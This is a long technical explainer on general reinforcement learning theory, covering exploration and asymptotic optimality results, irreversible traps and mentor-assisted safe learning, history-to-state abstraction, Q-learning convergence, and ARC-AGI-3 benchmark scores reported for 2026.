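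The argument requires T to be a fixed number, because T is part of the definition of the second environment. T is fixed if the policy is deterministic. A policy that acts at random can forever keep a small, shrinking chance of a long run of downs. This lowers its value only slightly, because the value is an average over the agent's possible future actions and a bad run is unlikely. Leike and Hutter still listed strong optimality as impossible in 2015. Leike stresses in his thesis that the theorem covers only deterministic policies.

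Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can compute which action the policy will take and reward only the others. For some discount functions, they showed that incomputable deterministic policies also fail to be weakly optimal. With weights 1/(k(k + 1)), for example, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so the agent may have to explore from step t to step 2t to get a large reward. An agent that does this infinitely often loses a fixed share of its lifetime, and an agent that doesn't can miss the reward.

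### Why single random actions are not enough

In a bandit, one pull of a lever gives a sample of its payoff. The agent only needs to pull a random lever with probability 1/t at step t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the agent tries every lever infinitely often while exploring less and less.

In the up–down environment, an agent that tries a single down gets 0 and learns nothing about what 29 downs would do. Suppose the agent explores independently at each step t with probability 1/t. It then explores at both t and t + 1 with probability 1/(t(t + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1/1,000 from step 1,000 onwards, so the chance that the agent explores even twice in a row from then on is at most 0.1%.

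An agent can also explore single actions at the wrong times. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider environments with features that can be observed only at exponentially rarer moments. Suppose an action has an unusual effect only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore at an expected 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 of these steps over its lifetime. Exploring more often helps in this environment but fails in one where the opportunities are rarer still. AIQI avoids both problems by never reducing its exploration rate, which is why its guarantee includes a margin of error.

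### Bursts of exploration

Lattimore and Hutter propose exploring in bursts that get longer. Their agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with its history. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it begins a burst of about log n steps in which it chooses every action by flipping a coin. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1.

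The proof has three parts. First, the agent only moves down the list and never past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model. Second, the best policy for this model can't be clearly worse, on average over time, than the best policy for the true environment. If it were, infinitely many bursts would begin at moments when the difference matters. In each burst, the coin flips would have some fixed chance of matching the truly best actions for a whole effective horizon, so a match would eventually occur and produce percepts that contradict the model the agent had settled on. Third, the bursts take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, about a hundred of the first million steps.

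The agent needs an extremely long time to benefit from this. With natural logarithms, bursts aren't long enough to contain 29 downs until about step 1.4 trillion. Even then, 29 coin flips all come up "down" only once in 537 million attempts on average.

In 2013, Lattimore combined exploration bursts with a Bayesian agent called BayesExp. It decides when to explore by calculating how much information it could gain over an effective horizon, rather than at random. The gain is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs now. If the gain is above a threshold, which shrinks over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite, so the bursts become rare. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments,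 including noisy ones, if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, makes an agent explore without measuring information. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to countable classes of arbitrary environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a full effective horizon, and then draws again.

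With Thompson sampling, the agent in front of the third door would half the time pick the world where the door always gives a reward, and open it. Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior in the light maze. About one pick in 21 comes from the ordinary mixture instead of ν. If the agent picks a world where the right door is best after green, it opens that door. In ν, opening it would lead to the same blank percept forever, so the next coloured light reduces the weight of ν to 0.

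Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, so the agent keeps picking the true environment and following its best policy. Any other environment that keeps its weight must give predictions that get closer and closer to the true environment's under the policies the agent follows. If an environment wrongly implies that another policy is better, the agent will eventually pick that environment, try the policy and reject the environment.

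Leike and colleagues also gave an example where the agent isn't strongly optimal. One action always gives 1/2, and taking the other action twice might lead to a better reward, but only after some unknown step k. No failure rules out larger values of k, so the agent has to keep testing. Halfway through a test it would do better to turn back, but it has committed to the policy it picked. With γ = 0.9, it falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 in each of infinitely many tests. They left open whether the agent is weakly optimal, but later papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it as weakly optimal.

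Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward while it explores. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 others always gives 1 while the rest give 0. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent pulls the first lever forever, and over 100 steps it loses a total of 1 compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. The Bayesian agent never becomes optimal in this world, but its total reward stays far higher for a long time.

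### Optimism over a class of models

UCRL2 explores by acting as if the true MDP were the most rewarding one that fits its counts. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) applies the same principle to any finite class of environments, without requiring states to recur. In the deterministic case, the agent considers the environments consistent with its history and picks the one where it could achieve the highest value. It then follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts the environment.

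If observations never contradict the chosen environment, the agent receives all the reward predicted for that environment. This is at least as much as the best policy would earn in the true environment, because the true environment was among the candidates. Each contradiction eliminates at least one environment, so the agent eventually acts optimally at every step.

This argument even gives a finite bound. A contradiction can spoil only the steps within one effective horizon before it. For a class of N environments and values between 0 and 1, the number of steps with a gap above ε is at most

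N · ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ).

With 200 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 9,200 steps. The number of possible histories doesn't appear in the formula.

When environments are noisy, observations may never completely rule out a wrong one. The agent then drops every environment that gives the history a probability less than z times the highest given by any environment. With N environments, the agent eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1). For 200 environments and z = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 98%.

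The guarantee requires a finite class of environments, or an infinite one that a finite set can approximate closely. If the class includes all computable environments, there is always another hypothesis in which a reward of 1 follows some longer run of downs, so an optimistic agent would keep testing these hypotheses forever.

### An agent that is strongly optimal

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) settled an open question by showing that a randomized policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The paper's agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), is strongly optimal with probability 1 if its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting.

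Inq plans expeditions. For every length m, the m-step expedition is the plan for the next m steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq may take an action from an expedition that starts now or from one that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. The probability of following a particular one is

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain },

where η is a constant. The first term makes all the probabilities add up to at most 1. If no expedition is chosen, Inq takes the action that is best under its current mixture.

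Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36, so its chance of finishing is at most 1 in 46,656. This lack of commitment is why Inq succeeds where Thompson sampling fails. In the middle of an expedition, Inq will still probably do what is best from there, so its value doesn't collapse every time it starts to explore.

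In the proof, a prior of finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probabilities of all expeditions go to 0. If even the most informative expedition of a given length brings almost no information, the mixture must already predict the results of every plan of that length accurately. With accurate predictions for everything within its horizon, Inq can choose the best policy, and by then it hardly ever explores.

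The proof gives no limit on how long this takes. The chance that Inq completes 29 downs from a given step through the 29-step expedition alone is less than 1 in 10¹²⁷. Inq is also incomputable, like every agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit.

They tested an approximation of Inq in small grids where one cell gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent enters it. Averaged over 50 simulations, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a 10 × 10 grid. In a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, so when Thompson sampling picked a world in which the reward was further away, it moved at random, while the other two kept heading for unvisited cells. Exploring well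 in these grids just means visiting new cells, so the test doesn't cover the harder cases that motivate Inq.

### Two doors and no way back

All these agents learn by trying things, which works only if the agent can recover from the result. Suppose an agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The good door is on the left in world A and on the right in world B, and both worlds are equally likely.

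An agent that opens the left door with probability q has a value of q in world A and 1 − q in world B. No q is optimal in both, because world A requires q = 1 and world B requires q = 0. The agent can guarantee at most 1/2, by flipping a coin. If the doors were the levers of a bandit, an agent that chose wrong first would lose one reward and know the right choice for every later step. Here, after a wrong choice, the agent knows which door was right but can no longer choose it.

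Asymptotic optimality does not measure this loss, because every policy earns the same reward once the agent has gone through a door. Even the policy that always opens the left door is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class.

Regret does count the loss, because it compares the agent with a policy that chose correctly at the start. After T steps, the expected regret is at least T/2 in one of the two worlds, whatever the agent does. Both worlds are computable, so a universal agent has to consider both. Therefore, no agent can guarantee that its average regret shrinks in every computable environment.

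### Recoverability and value-stability

To guarantee low regret, one has to exclude worlds like these. Ergodicity excludes them by requiring that the agent can return to every state, but a universal agent's histories never repeat. Two weaker conditions require only that the agent can get back to a high level of reward.

Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if early mistakes matter less and less. Suppose one agent always follows the best policy, and another does the worst it can until step t and then switches to the best policy. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values from step t onwards goes to 0 as t grows.

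If the environment is recoverable, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has an average regret per step that goes to 0. The theorem also requires discount weights that are positive and never increase, and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t. It does not give a rate of convergence.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount. Suppose one room of a building gives a reward of 1 at every step, another gives 0, and walking from the second to the first takes ten steps. With γ = 0.9, an agent in the second room has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, compared with 1 in the first. This difference is the same at every step, so the building isn't recoverable even though the agent can always walk back. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t, and at step one million the same walk lowers the value by only about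 0.005. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite POMDP in which some policy leads from any state to any other is recoverable.

Ryabko and Hutter had earlier proposed value-stability, a condition for agents that seek to maximize long-run average reward without discounting. It requires that, after any history of k steps, some policy can earn a total reward over the next n steps that falls short of the optimal level by at most d(k) + εn, for any ε > 0. The term d(k) allows for reward lost while recovering from the first k steps, and it must grow more slowly than k. The policy may miss this bound, but the probability of missing it must shrink fast enough as n grows that its sum over all n is finite.

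For example, the condition can hold if a mistake at step k takes about √k steps to repair, which is 100 steps for a mistake at step 10,000. It fails if the repair takes as long as the agent has already been running, because the agent could repeatedly lose half its total running time. Ryabko and Hutter showed that, for any countable family of value-stable environments, a single agent can achieve the best long-run average in each of them. Their agent also explores in bursts. Sunehag and Hutter call the condition restrictive. The two-door worlds violate both conditions, since an agent cannot recover from the wrong door under any policy.

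### What strong optimality leads to in a dangerous world

An agent can't find out from its own experience whether it lives in a recoverable environment, because the test would be to make the mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper of 2020 asks what happens to an asymptotically optimal agent if it doesn't. The main theorem has two premises:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.
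2. In the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

It follows that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent has no recognisable recurring opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself.

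The reasoning resembles the up–down proof. Suppose a situation keeps recurring and the agent has stopped trying a certain course of action there. Some computable environment agrees with everything the agent has experienced but gives almost the highest possible reward for that course of action. The agent would miss this reward, so it wouldn't be optimal in that environment. To keep its guarantee of optimality, it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%. The No Heaven assumption is necessary because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has nothing better to look for. Cohen and colleagues add that, even without this assumption, their conclusion holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

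The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent survives, and an agent that explores as rarely as Inq could survive for an immense time. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal. The dogmatic prior shows the same conflict in an agent that avoids exploring. Fear of hell keeps the agent from a better door when hell doesn't exist, but would save it if hell did. Until the agent tries the action, its history is the same in both cases, so it can judge which is true only from its prior. Leike and Hutter had already doubted in 2015 that weak optimality is a good goal, because BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

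*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for several learning agents, recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to counter bad priors. This restores asymptotic optimality, as the paper says, but in an environment with traps, the same exploration puts the agent at risk.

### Asking for help

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action from someone who already knows the result. In the two-door example, being told which world it is in would help the agent more than any policy could.

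Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Like Inq, it is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than the asymptotically optimal agents and better than its mentor. Mentee can outperform its mentor because it can use what it learned under the mentor's guidance to plan something better. But the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if neither of them ever opens the third door in the light maze, Mentee may never learn that it always gives a reward.

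More recent work aims for finite guarantees. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent for MDPs in which some moves are irreversible. With help from a mentor, who doesn't have to be optimal, the agent's average regret goes to 0. The paper describes this as the first such result for large or infinite MDPs of this kind.

The agent relies on a measure of similarity between states, so that advice about one state also applies to others nearby. Earlier methods by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019) don't need such a measure. They also avoid the regret bound typical of methods that use one, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The measure is the main difficulty for a universal agent, because Hutter argued that no obvious similarity relation works in every environment.

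A mentor may also be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without one, in a bandit problem where the agent sees an input before each choice and may decline to act. Some errors are irreparable. A self-driving car, for example, can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. The agent therefore acts, and learns, only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic, roughly when the input is close enough to what it already knows. This again requires judging which situations are alike, and it also requires a safe way to do nothing. An agent in front of the two doors can stay outside, but if staying outside brings no reward, it does no better than an agent that has opened the wrong door.

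## Turning histories into states that recur

Whether or not a mentor is available, learning safely depends on judging which situations are alike. An agent that can judge this well can also use ordinary reinforcement learning. It sorts its histories into a small number of groups and treats each group as a state. The history still grows at every step, but the states recur, so the agent can again learn from counts and averages. No rule for grouping histories works in every environment, so the agent has to find one that suits its own.

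### Summaries of the light maze

A state abstraction is a map φ that assigns a state φ(h) to every history h. The simplest maps keep only the latest percepts. After the first trial of the light maze there are six different percepts: a red or a green light, each with or without a reward, a grey corridor step, and the doors.

| Map | States | Table entries (two actions) | Best reward per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
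| Last percept | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Last four percepts | 17 | 34 | 0.5 |
| Last five percepts | 20 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Colour of the last light | 2 | 4 | 0.9 |

The last four percepts start one step after the light. At the doors they are always grey, grey, grey and doors, so the agent still has to guess, even though it has nearly three times as many entries to fill as with one percept. The last five percepts include the light, but also the reward from the previous trial, which is irrelevant, so the agent has four door states when two would be enough.

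Keeping irrelevant details quickly multiplies the number of states. If each corridor step were light grey or dark grey at random, the five-percept map would have 160 states, while the colour map would still have two. The agent needs only the colour to choose a door, since the corridor offers no choice. But the colour isn't a Markov state, because it leaves out how far along the corridor the agent is and therefore when the next reward could come.

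### Feature reinforcement learning

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the agent should choose the map from histories to states itself, using only its own experience. Designers usually choose the map by hand, and which features are relevant depends on the task. Hutter notes that a driver can ignore small details of an image that would matter a great deal to someone buying a painting that may be a copy.

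The method starts with a set of candidate maps and gives each a cost:

Cost(φ | h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ).

CL stands for code length, the number of bits needed to write something down. The last term penalises complicated maps. The other two measure how compactly one can record the agent's states and rewards if one treats the states as an MDP. For each state and action, the code lists the states that came next. For each combination of state, action and next state, it lists the rewards. A list of n symbols of m kinds, with observed frequencies p₁, …, pₘ, takes about

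n · H + ((m − 1)/2) · log₂ n bits, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the list itself, which is small if the symbols are predictable. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the frequencies. A sample of n symbols determines a frequency only to within about 1/√n, so each frequency needs only ½ log₂ n bits.

If there are too few states, the rewards look random and need a longer code. Having too many leaves little data for each state, and the frequencies take up more space. If every history is its own state, no state repeats, so the code has no frequencies to use.

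Hutter illustrates this with a process in which each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the latest one. The candidate maps keep the last k observations. By Hutter's formulas, the code length for 1,000 steps is about 2,015 bits for k = 0, 2,036 for k = 1, 1,096 for k = 2 and 1,279 for k = 3. The map with the shortest code keeps exactly the two observations that determine the reward. After only 20 steps, keeping nothing gives a slightly shorter code than keeping two, at 46 bits against 48, because there isn't enough data for the extra states to reduce the total length.

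### Trouble with the cost and the search

The same cost gives a less satisfactory ranking in the light maze. Suppose the agent acts at random for long enough that only the part of the cost that grows with every trial matters. With the last five percepts as the state, the cost is then 1.47 bits per trial, with 1 bit for the colour of the next light and 0.47 for the noisy reward. The cost is 2.00 bits with the last four percepts, 3.83 with the colour of the last light, and 4.75 with the last percept.

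The best map on this list allows optimal behaviour, as it should. But the colour map, which lets the agent act perfectly, has a much higher cost than the four-percept map, which only lets it guess. The colour map's cost is high because its states don't predict when the next light will appear, which the agent doesn't need to know. The cost measures how well a map turns experience into an MDP, not how well an agent can act using the map.

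The standard statistical principle of choosing the shortest description of the data isn't enough to choose between maps from histories to states. Hutter explains that the states aren't data, because each map creates its own. Two maps therefore encode different state sequences, and only the rewards are common to both.

Checking whether the agent's values are consistent doesn't work either. Hutter's later paper, *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), notes that the Bellman equations for the states have an exact solution for every map, even one that puts all histories into a single state. An agent that uses only the last percept in the light maze expects 0.5 from each door and receives 0.5, so its own table doesn't reveal the problem. Hutter suggests comparing maps instead. Merging two states of a finer map does no harm if they have the same values and the same best action, but it loses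 information if they differ in either.

Even with a good cost function, the agent has to find the best map among an enormous number. A natural way to search is to make small changes, such as splitting a state or lengthening the window by one percept, and keep those that lower the cost. In the light maze, windows of one to five percepts have costs of 4.75, 4.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.47 bits per trial. Adding the fourth percept increases the number of states from 14 to 17 without lowering the cost, so this search stops at three percepts, before the window is long enough to include the light. The search also fails in the coin example, where keeping one observation has a higher cost than keeping none. Hutter lists many other search methods, from random search to genetic programming, and considers inventing good candidate maps the hardest part.

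### Belief states and predictive states

A belief state can also summarize the history. Hutter points out that a rounded version can serve as the map φ, but the agent still needs a model of the hidden states to calculate it.

A predictive state representation replaces hidden states with the probabilities that a fixed set of tests would succeed. Each test is a sequence of future actions and percepts. In the light maze, one useful test is to walk to the doors, open the left one and receive a reward. Its probability is 0.9 after a red light and 0.1 after a green one, so this number carries the same information as the colour. The agent can check such predictions against its experience, whereas it never observes a hidden state. It still has to discover which tests are enough and how to update their probabilities. Hutter wrote in 2009 that proper learning algorithms were still missing, though researchers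 have developed some since.

### Grouping histories by value

The 2009 method looks for states that are at least approximately Markov. Hutter showed in 2014 that an agent doesn't need states to be even approximately Markov. Q\*(h, a) denotes the same optimal value as in Q-learning, but with the full history h in place of a state. It can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose that Q\*(h, a) differs by at most ε between any two histories with the same state. Now construct an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the histories in each state, with any weights. A policy that is optimal in this artificial MDP loses at most

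2ε/(1 − γ)²

in the real environment, after every history, whether or not the states are Markov. The proof has three steps:

1. Let δ be the largest difference between a value in the artificial MDP and the corresponding Q\*. Errors in the value of the next state count only γ times as much, and grouping adds at most ε. Therefore δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ).
2. An agent that chooses the best action according to values that are off by at most δ loses at most 2δ by that choice.
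3. The agent can lose this much at every step. The discounted sum of these losses is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is the bound.

In the light maze with γ = 0.9, the best achievable value is 1.44 at the light and 1.60, 1.78 and 1.98 at the three corridor steps, whatever the colour. At the doors, choosing the correct one is worth 2.20 and choosing the other is worth 1.40. Grouping histories with the same values therefore gives six states: one for the light, three for the corridor, and two for the doors, one for each colour. These states aren't Markov, because the history at the last corridor step determines which door state comes next, but the state alone doesn't. Yet the artificial MDP gives exactly the right policy. The agent still has to remember the colour while it walks, but it doesn't need separate table entries for each colour in the corridor.

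Hutter then turns this into a bound for every environment. Round each Q\*(h, a) to a grid and put all histories with the same rounded values into one state. If d is the loss one is willing to accept and A is the number of actions, the number of states needed is at most

(3 / (d(1 − γ)³))^A.

With γ = 0.9, two actions and d = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), this is 9 million. It doesn't depend on how many hidden states the environment has, how far back its memory reaches, or how long the agent has lived. But it grows exponentially with the number of actions, and for ten actions it is about 6 × 10³⁴. Hutter also described a coarser grouping that uses only the optimal value and the best action. The number of groups would then grow only in proportion to the number of actions, but he left open whether this grouping works when the values within a group are only approximately equal.

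Hutter raises the objection that the map depends on Q\*. An agent that knew Q\* could choose the best action without using states. The theorem shows that a small set of states exists for every environment, but to benefit from this result, an agent needs a collection of candidate maps that includes a good one and some way of recognising which one is good.

### When grouping by the best action fails

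Histories cannot always share a state just because the same action is best after each of them. Hutter shows this with an example of two situations, pictured here as a poor room and a rich room. Action x gives a reward of 1/6 in the poor room and 1 in the rich one, and always leads to the poor room. Action y gives 0 in the poor room and 1/2 in the rich one, and leads to either room with equal probability. For an agent that cares only about the next reward, x is better in both rooms.

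Suppose the agent treats both rooms as one state. If it always takes x, it stays in the poor room and averages 1/6. If it always takes y, it spends half its time in each room and averages 1/4. It concludes that y is better because it attributes the rich room's advantages to y.

The colour map in the light maze carries a similar risk because it maps the doors and the corridor to the same state although their values differ. As long as the agent chooses by colour alone, the averages for both actions cover the same mixture of corridor and doors. After a red light, "left" then averages 0.18 per step and "right" 0.02. But the agent might instead learn from the records of another agent that chose left 90% of the time in the corridor and 10% at the doors. After a red light, "left" would then average about 0.02 and "right" about 0.07, so the agent would wrongly learn to go right.

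### Learning without the Markov property

An agent with a suitable map can estimate the artificial MDP by counting visits. Hutter proves that the observed frequencies converge to the MDP's probabilities if, for example, the sequence of states and rewards is stationary and ergodic. Histories mapped to the same state may have different transition probabilities, since the agent only needs their average. Hutter also suggests that these results might explain why Q-learning often works in environments that aren't MDPs.

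In 2018, Majeed and Hutter proved that tabular Q-learning converges to Q\* if Q\* is the same for all histories that share a state and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This holds even if the environment has infinitely many hidden states.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* reports two tests of this result. One uses an example of Hutter's in which four observations form two states. After one of the observations in state 0, the reward is 0 and state 1 always follows. After the other, with γ = 0.9, the reward is about 0.24 and either state follows with equal probability. Both observations have a value of 4.74, because the second one's higher reward offsets its lower chance of leading to state 1, which has a value of 5.26. Q-learning started with values of 8 for state 0 and 3 for state 1, which is the wrong order, and converged to the correct values over 40 runs.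 The other test used an environment with infinitely many underlying states, which the map reduced to three.

Q-learning can converge without learning a good policy. In the light maze, with the last percept as its state, it converges to a table that is useless at the doors. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) reviews similar results for POMDPs. If the agent uses a window of recent observations as its state, Q-learning converges, and the result is nearly optimal under a condition called filter stability, which roughly means that older observations matter less and less to the agent's belief about the hidden state. In the light maze, an old observation matters until the agent reaches the doors, so the window must at least cover the corridor.

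### A regret bound for a small agent

None of these results gives an upper bound on how long learning takes. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) prove one in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*. Their agent uses a fixed rule to compute its next state from its current state, its action and the new observation, and it applies Q-learning to these agent states. Each update includes a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has taken that action in that state, and the agent gradually extends its planning horizon.

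Two quantities describe how difficult the problem is. The distortion, Δ, is the largest difference in Q\* between two histories that share an agent state, taken over all sufficiently long planning horizons. The averaging time, τ, describes how long it takes to estimate a policy's long-run average reward. From any history, the policy's average reward over the next T steps must be within τ/T of that long-run average.

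If the distortion is zero, then apart from constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ (√(SA) + τ) · T^(4/5) + SA · T^(1/5) + τ⁵.

S is the number of agent states, and τ is the averaging time of the best policy that chooses actions by agent state. The bound does not include the number of environment states. The regret is relative to the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve, including policies that use the entire history. The tradeoff for this generality is slow learning. Once T is large, the agent needs about 32 times as many steps to halve its average regret per step, while UCRL2 needs four times as many.

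If the distortion isn't zero, the agent's long-run loss is at most 4Δ per step. Dong and colleagues also show that in some environments, no policy based on the same agent states can lose less than Δ. When the agent state in the light maze is the last percept, Δ is at least 0.8, so the bound allows a loss of at least 3.2 per step, which guarantees nothing because rewards never exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.08 per step.

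A second bound compares the agent only with policies whose averaging time is at most a chosen τ. It has the same form as the first, plus a term of order Δ · T. The agent can therefore do well compared with policies that can be evaluated quickly, however long the best policy would take to evaluate.

Dong and colleagues illustrate their Q-learning agent with a service station, where each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes in each step with probability 1/2. The number of new customers depends on the longest of the last dozen waits, but the agent's state records only whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents never stopped using slow service. The Q-learning agent eventually learned that fast service attracts customers, even without a record of past waits in its state.

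The definition of averaging time excludes traps. In the example with two doors and no way back, no policy has the same long-run average after both doors, so every averaging time is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The agent's designer also has to supply the state rule, because the agent doesn't search for one.

### Neural networks as learned similarity

Most practical agents replace the table with a function that has adjustable weights. In the simplest case, the designer chooses features f₁, f₂, … of a history and action, and the estimate is a weighted sum:

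Q(h, a) = w₁f₁(h, a) + w₂f₂(h, a) + …

When the estimate for (h, a) turns out to be wrong, the agent moves each weight in proportion to the error and the corresponding feature. The estimate for any other pair (h′, a′) then changes by

α · error · [f₁(h, a)f₁(h′, a′) + f₂(h, a)f₂(h′, a′) + …].

The sum in brackets measures how similar the two pairs are. A table is the special case with one feature per entry, where the similarity between different entries is always 0. If the features combine the colour of the last light and the choice of door, a single reward in the maze with two shades of grey changes the estimates for all 16 door states that follow a red light.

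A neural network learns its features along with the weights, so its similarity relation adapts to the task. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in 2013 and in 2015 reported human-level play in many Atari games. The network takes recent screen images as input and outputs a value for each action. Training uses the Q-learning error. To make training more stable, the agent replays stored experiences in random order and calculates its targets with an older copy of the network.

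The network learns which images to treat as alike, but the designer still fixes how many past percepts it receives. A DQN that receives only the last four would lose the colour of the light in the maze. A recurrent network has no such limit. Like the agent of Dong and colleagues, it combines its previous internal state with each new percept, but it learns the rule for combining them. Dong and colleagues give the example of MuZero, a later DeepMind agent that plays chess, Go and Atari games. Such a network can in principle carry the colour of the light through a corridor of any length, but it must learn to do so from rewards that arrive many steps later.

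This flexibility comes at the cost of the guarantees. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a separate entry for every pair, and a standard textbook example shows what can happen without one. Suppose a single weight w gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update of the first state changes w to

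w + 0.1 · (0.9 · 2w − w) = 1.08w.

After 100 such updates, the weight is about 2,200 times its original size. If the episode ends after the second state, each update there multiplies w by 0.6, which reduces the error. But if the agent updates the first state at least seven times as often as the second, the weight grows without limit. In a table, the two values would be independent and both would converge to 0.

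The bound of Dong and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it assumes a table and a fixed rule for the agent state. When a network changes its internal states during training, the same history can correspond to different states at different times. Nothing ensures that the similarity the network learns extends correctly to situations unlike those in its training.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

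One way to test learned similarity is to put the agent in environments it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark of 135 puzzle games, 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on the grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games use no text or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

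Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the participants who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. If the baseline is b and the AI system takes n actions, it scores (b/n)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above full marks. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Official runs stop a level after five times the human median.

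| Model | ARC Prize's standard test | With the model's earlier reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release, March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The comparable scores are in the middle column. They come from a standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both Astra results. The higher one comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, which is consistent only with the higher score.

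A model's weights don't change during a game, so whatever it learns about the game must be in the information it carries from one turn to the next. This information is its summary of the history, and the choice of summary can greatly affect its score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none in the harness that preserves more information, 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes Sol's low official score to the loss of its reasoning after each action. The size of that effect is less certain, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain in its title, while 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%. Those two scores probably come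 from different sets of games.

The limit on actions allows little learning by repetition. On a level with a human median of 20 actions, the official run ends after 100, when a tabular learner would still be collecting its first few samples. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can learn the rules of a new game from a few observations. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Such a rule applies to positions the model has never visited, as a hypothesis about the whole environment does.

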